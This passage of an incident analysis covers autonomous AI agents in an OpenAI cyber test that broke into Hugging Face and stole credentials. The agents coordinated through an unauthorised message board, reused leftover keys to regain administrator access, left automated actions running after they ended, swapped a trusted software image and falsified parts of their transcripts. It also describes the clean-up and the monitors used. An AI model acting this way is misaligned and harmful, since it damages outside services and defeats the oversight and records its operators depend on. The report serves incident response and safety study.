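A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. OpenAI could train two copies of a model in the same way, give only one access to a message board, and test both on a clean server. If the exposed copy created channels much more often, the board would be a likely cause. Wijk and colleagues could not test the research model because they had no access to it, and their remit did not cover how its behaviour arose in training.

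Training seems likely to have contributed to the July board, but how much of that contribution came from the first board has not been determined. A company that closes an unauthorised channel should therefore also examine any model it trained while the channel was open. In *What Happened*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's decision to let the models continue training "utterly insane". OpenAI stopped training the research model on 25 July, 19 days after it rebuilt the server.

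### Hugging Face's clean-up

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut the agents' network access on 13 July. This is one of the best-supported steps in the case because there is evidence from both Hugging Face and the agents. Hugging Face's records show the last action at 14:14 UTC that day, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' transcripts also show them losing access around then.

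Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company also closed the flaws the agents had used to enter, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution.

The team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to a SANS article by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident. The agents had scattered test code that responders could not distinguish from real malicious software. Rebuilding spared them from judging every file, but they could trust the other two-thirds only if they had correctly identified which machines the agents had reached.

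It was harder to establish which credentials the agents had taken. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. A summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Analysts found the rest after decoding traffic that the agents had disguised. Revoking only the secrets found by the simple search would have left the others in use. Replacing credentials more widely relies less on having a complete list, though Hugging Face had only begun that work when it published its disclosure.

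Hugging Face also compared its published software with the expected hashes, and everything matched. This is good evidence that the agents did not alter the software that users download, provided they could not also change the list of hashes.

A review of the company's source code found no unauthorised changes, according to noze. OpenAI's later report says that agents modified a private code repository on 13 July and proposed a change, which triggered an automatic test. The proposal was closed without entering the main code, and its branch was deleted. The two accounts can both be correct if the review covered only the code that remained afterwards, and not the deleted branch.

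Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the intrusion. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's description of about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", so the total is a minimum.

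On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had taken customers' or partners' data. By 27 July, it had confirmed that they had accessed five datasets containing test solutions and had read an internal database without changing it. Hugging Face used its traffic records to rule out bulk extraction, but the agents did take many credentials, which amount to far less data. OpenAI also reports that they downloaded four private code repositories. Although Hugging Face could replace the credentials, it could not recall copies of the code.

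### Credentials that were already revoked

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity involving the package server's credentials, and its responders began stopping the tests.

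The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that they had already been revoked, according to Willison. That was how the two companies discovered they were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI's technical report is more precise, stating that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. The companies had identified these credentials from different starting points, so even two matches are useful evidence that Hugging Face's list was accurate, though they do not show that it was complete.

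### Leftovers that other agents used

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. This is the clearest example of residual influence in the case, because the influence passed through stored files and can be identified without any theory about what a model learned in training.

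The stolen keys let the agents create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so deleting the existing administrator accounts would not have been enough. OpenAI also had to make the keys useless.

Wijk and colleagues found other signs that stopping an agent did not stop its work. Some agents had left automated actions that sent information to the message board after the agents had ended. By the morning of 12 July, all the main attack coordinators the researchers identified had ended, but the intrusion continued into the next day. Other agents could still use the tools, credentials and instructions on the board.

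Agents had also replaced a trusted software image in the package server's cache with their own version. Any workload that later requested the image could have run the agents' code. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, but this finding is only as reliable as the company's records of which workloads fetched the image.

### OpenAI's second clean-up

OpenAI's second clean-up went much further than its first:

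| Step | What it established | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped ExploitGym and blocked new runs | No new agents could start through that test | Whether agents had left work running elsewhere |
| Removed 22 administrator accounts and six containers that agents had created, and disabled 311 message stores | Those items were no longer available to agents | Whether there were others that responders had not found |
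| Reinstalled machines known to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster | Reinstalled machines no longer depended on the agents' changes | The state of other machines until the rebuild was finished |
| Blocked outbound traffic, then removed the package server from the agents' environment | Agents there could no longer use that server as a message board | Whether they could find another shared service |
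| Shut down the research model's family and locked its weights | The copies OpenAI had found could no longer run | Whether OpenAI had found every copy |
| Stopped training and using the research model and models derived from it | Those models would not learn or act further | Whether data they had already produced would reach another model |

The shutdown of the model family shows how an incomplete inventory can undermine a certificate. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using those models was shut down and the weights were locked. On 29 July, the company found and shut down another checkpoint that was still receiving a little traffic. The report of a complete shutdown had been wrong for six days, even though the overlooked checkpoint was inside the company's own systems.

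OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It also encrypted the research model and closed it to researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026). Keeping the weights preserves evidence for later study, but it means OpenAI has isolated the model without destroying it.

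Traces outside both companies are harder to account for. The Decoder reports that the agents used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services, two of them with read-only access, and passed data through public websites. OpenAI preserved and removed files from one outside account and found no evidence of wider harm to these services. But it could not inspect all of the services' internal records, so it could not confirm on its own that no copies remained.

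### How complete the records were

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main July board. To estimate how much was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board.

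Some gaps arose because the agents' containers had restarted and erased recent activity. Agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators should check an agent's transcript against records that the agent could not alter. The copy of the message board may also be altered or incomplete, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to the underlying systems that they could feasibly edit or delete messages. The researchers found no successful deletion but could not rule one out.

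They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts because there were too many to read by hand. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Their review did not cover the clean-up. The evidence that the clean-up worked therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both have an interest in showing that they removed everything.

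### Conditions for restarting

OpenAI's plan addresses several of the failures in its first response. The company is building tools to find and stop tests across its systems by workload, type of agent or task. It is also defining who must respond to signs of misbehaviour, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI has expanded its use of monitors that examine models' reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate comes from applying the monitors to a known incident, so it does not show how well they would detect other kinds of misbehaviour.

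The company is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. If a clean-up misses some of the messages that agents left for one another, this training could reduce their influence.

OpenAI was more cautious about restarting after the second clean-up. In July, it had resumed cyber tests two days after taking the package server offline. By 26 August, it was slowly resuming some research under the new controls, while its largest planned training run remained on hold.
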